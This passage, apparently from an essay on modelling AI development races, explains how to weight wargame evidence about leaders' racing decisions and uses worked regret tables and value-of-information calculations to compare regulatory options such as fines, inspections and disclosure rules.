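Reducing the weight from full to one tenth barely changes the mean but makes the interval more than twice as wide. At one-tenth weight, a modeller can say that racing is probably more common than not, but can't rule out a rate of 30 or 90 percent.

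Choosing the weight takes judgement, though part of it can be calculated. For example, if shared facilitators reduce the 43 games to about 18 independent ones, the weight should be about 0.4. It should be lower still because the players aren't presidents and the catastrophe isn't real, but we can't calculate from the sessions how much lower. A weight of 0.1 treats the 43 sessions as being as informative as watching real leaders make about four such decisions. Someone who finds that too generous should choose a lower weight, and in any case should report the results for several weights.

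The weight matters most when evidence from real decisions arrives. Suppose real leaders face the same decision three times and hold back every time. At full weight, the modeller's mean probability of racing falls only from 0.69 to 0.65. At one tenth weight, it falls from 0.63 to 0.43, so the modeller expects restraint slightly more often than racing.

A serious limitation of discounting is that it treats a biased sample as if it were a small one. The mean moved from 0.69 towards 0.5 because the flat prior is centred there, not because players are more reckless than leaders. Extra sessions can also still create false confidence if the weight is fixed. With 4,300 sessions and the same share of races, a weight of one tenth would give an interval of 0.65 to 0.74.

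A better approach is to include the difference between players and leaders in the model. In the example, players' log-odds of racing are ln(30/13), or 0.84. Suppose the modeller thinks that leaders' log-odds are 0.5 lower than players', with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate for leaders is then 58 percent, with a range of about 15 to 92 percent. Even with 4,300 sessions, the range would be about 16 to 91 percent. The 0.5 and the 1 are also judgements, but they describe something researchers could measure, such as the gap between players' and officials' answers in a choice experiment.

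### Policies that work across a range

A modeller's range for D/V may be too wide to put much confidence in any single value. Robust decision-making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, is designed for this situation. Analysts run a model over the whole plausible range of its parameters and record where each policy does badly. They then look for a policy with acceptable results across that range, or change a promising one to fix its failures and run the model again.

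As an example, a regulator faces one lab that follows the simple decision rule. The lab correctly believes that a fast win has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. Its chance of causing a disaster is 21 percent if it goes fast and 4 percent if it goes slow. In this example, society loses 100 units from a disaster and 5 from the delay of going slow, so the average loss is 21 if the lab goes fast and 9 if it goes slow.

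The regulator has three options. It can leave the lab alone, in which case the lab goes fast if D/V is below 0.76. It can impose the largest fine the law allows, which reduces the lab's payoff by a tenth of V and has an administrative cost of 1 unit. The lab then gains 0.03V − 0.17D by going fast, so it goes fast only if D/V is below 0.18. Or the regulator can spend 4 units on inspectors who make the lab go slow whatever it prefers.

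The table shows the total cost of each option at three values of D/V. Regret is an option's total cost minus that of the best option at the same D/V.

| Policy | D/V = 0.1 | D/V = 0.5 | D/V = 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lab alone | 21 | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| Fine | 22 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Inspections | 13 | 13 | 13 | 4 |

Inspections are the best policy only if D/V is very low, but they are never more than 4 units worse than the best alternative. A regulator who can't narrow the range of D/V would have good reason to choose them.

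If new evidence ruled out any D/V below 0.18, the fine would work at every remaining value and its largest regret would fall to 1, so the regulator should switch to it. Cutting the top of the range from 5 to 1 would not change the choice, because labs with ratios of 1 and 5 behave the same way under all three policies. Narrowing a range changes the choice only if it removes values at which another policy would be better.

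The regulator should also vary its assumption about what the lab believes. If the lab thinks the risk is 20 percent when it is 30, the fine works only if D/V is above 1. The regulator could fix this by publishing safety tests that convince the lab of the true risk, or by using inspections, which don't depend on the lab's beliefs. Robust decision-making is most useful at this step, because a modeller who assumed a single belief would have missed the failure.

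Game data can help a modeller widen a range that is too narrow, even if they don't give a precise estimate. Suppose a modeller has assumed from leaders' speeches that D/V is at least 5, and a team's choice in a game implies a ratio below 2. The team may be more reckless than real leaders, but the modeller has a good reason to check whether a policy also works at lower values.

Games can also sometimes help rule out an extreme value. Most incentives in a game push players towards racing, so restraint is usually stronger evidence than recklessness. If many teams slowed down despite believing that a fast win had only a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster, a D/V of 0.1 for real leaders would look less plausible. That inference would be weaker if the teams were performing for safety researchers.

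Players may also react in ways that the model leaves out. Labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and can't attack each other, whereas runners-up in Intelligence Rising sometimes attacked the leader. A modeller could add attacks at several different probabilities and check whether a common rule still lowers the risk. The paid race experiment supports a milder reaction, in which a rival's unsafe move makes a player 7 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose one too. If a policy works at both ends of that range, the difference between the experiment's two regressions doesn't affect the decision.

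### When a better estimate is worth paying for

The regulator can also calculate how much it should pay for better information. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that D/V is below 0.18, a 30 percent chance that it is between 0.18 and 0.76, and a 50 percent chance that it is higher. The average cost is then 15 units for leaving the lab alone, 12.4 for the fine and 13 for inspections. To minimize average cost, the regulator should choose the fine, even though inspections have a smaller maximum regret.

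If the regulator could learn the exact D/V before deciding, it would pick the best policy each time and the average cost would fall by 2.3 units, to 10.1. The most valuable cut-off to investigate is 0.18, where the fine stops working. Knowing only whether D/V is above or below it is worth 1.8 units, compared with 1.4 for 0.76, where an unregulated lab starts to race.

Weak evidence is worth much less, and may be worth nothing. The fine has a lower average cost than inspections as long as the chance of a D/V below 0.18 is less than 25 percent. Games that could only move the regulator's estimate of that chance from 20 percent to somewhere between 15 and 24 percent would never change the decision. If the games could raise the estimate to 30 percent, they would be worth running.

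In some models, a more precise estimate of a parameter wouldn't determine the outcome. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers, racing and a safe pace are both equilibria when the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, so narrowing an estimate of the hazard from 0.6–0.9 to 0.7–0.8 would leave both possible. It would be much more useful to narrow it from 0.3–0.9 to 0.6–0.9, because that would rule out values below 0.5, where the firms can't sustain a safe pace.

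Fudenberg and Koh also find that a safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for longer, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. If the hazard is in the middle range, a regulator might therefore gain more by requiring companies to disclose their internal models than by estimating the hazard better. To help test such a rule in games, a facilitator could reveal every team's capabilities immediately in half the sessions and two turns late in the others, then compare how often the teams keep to an agreed pace.
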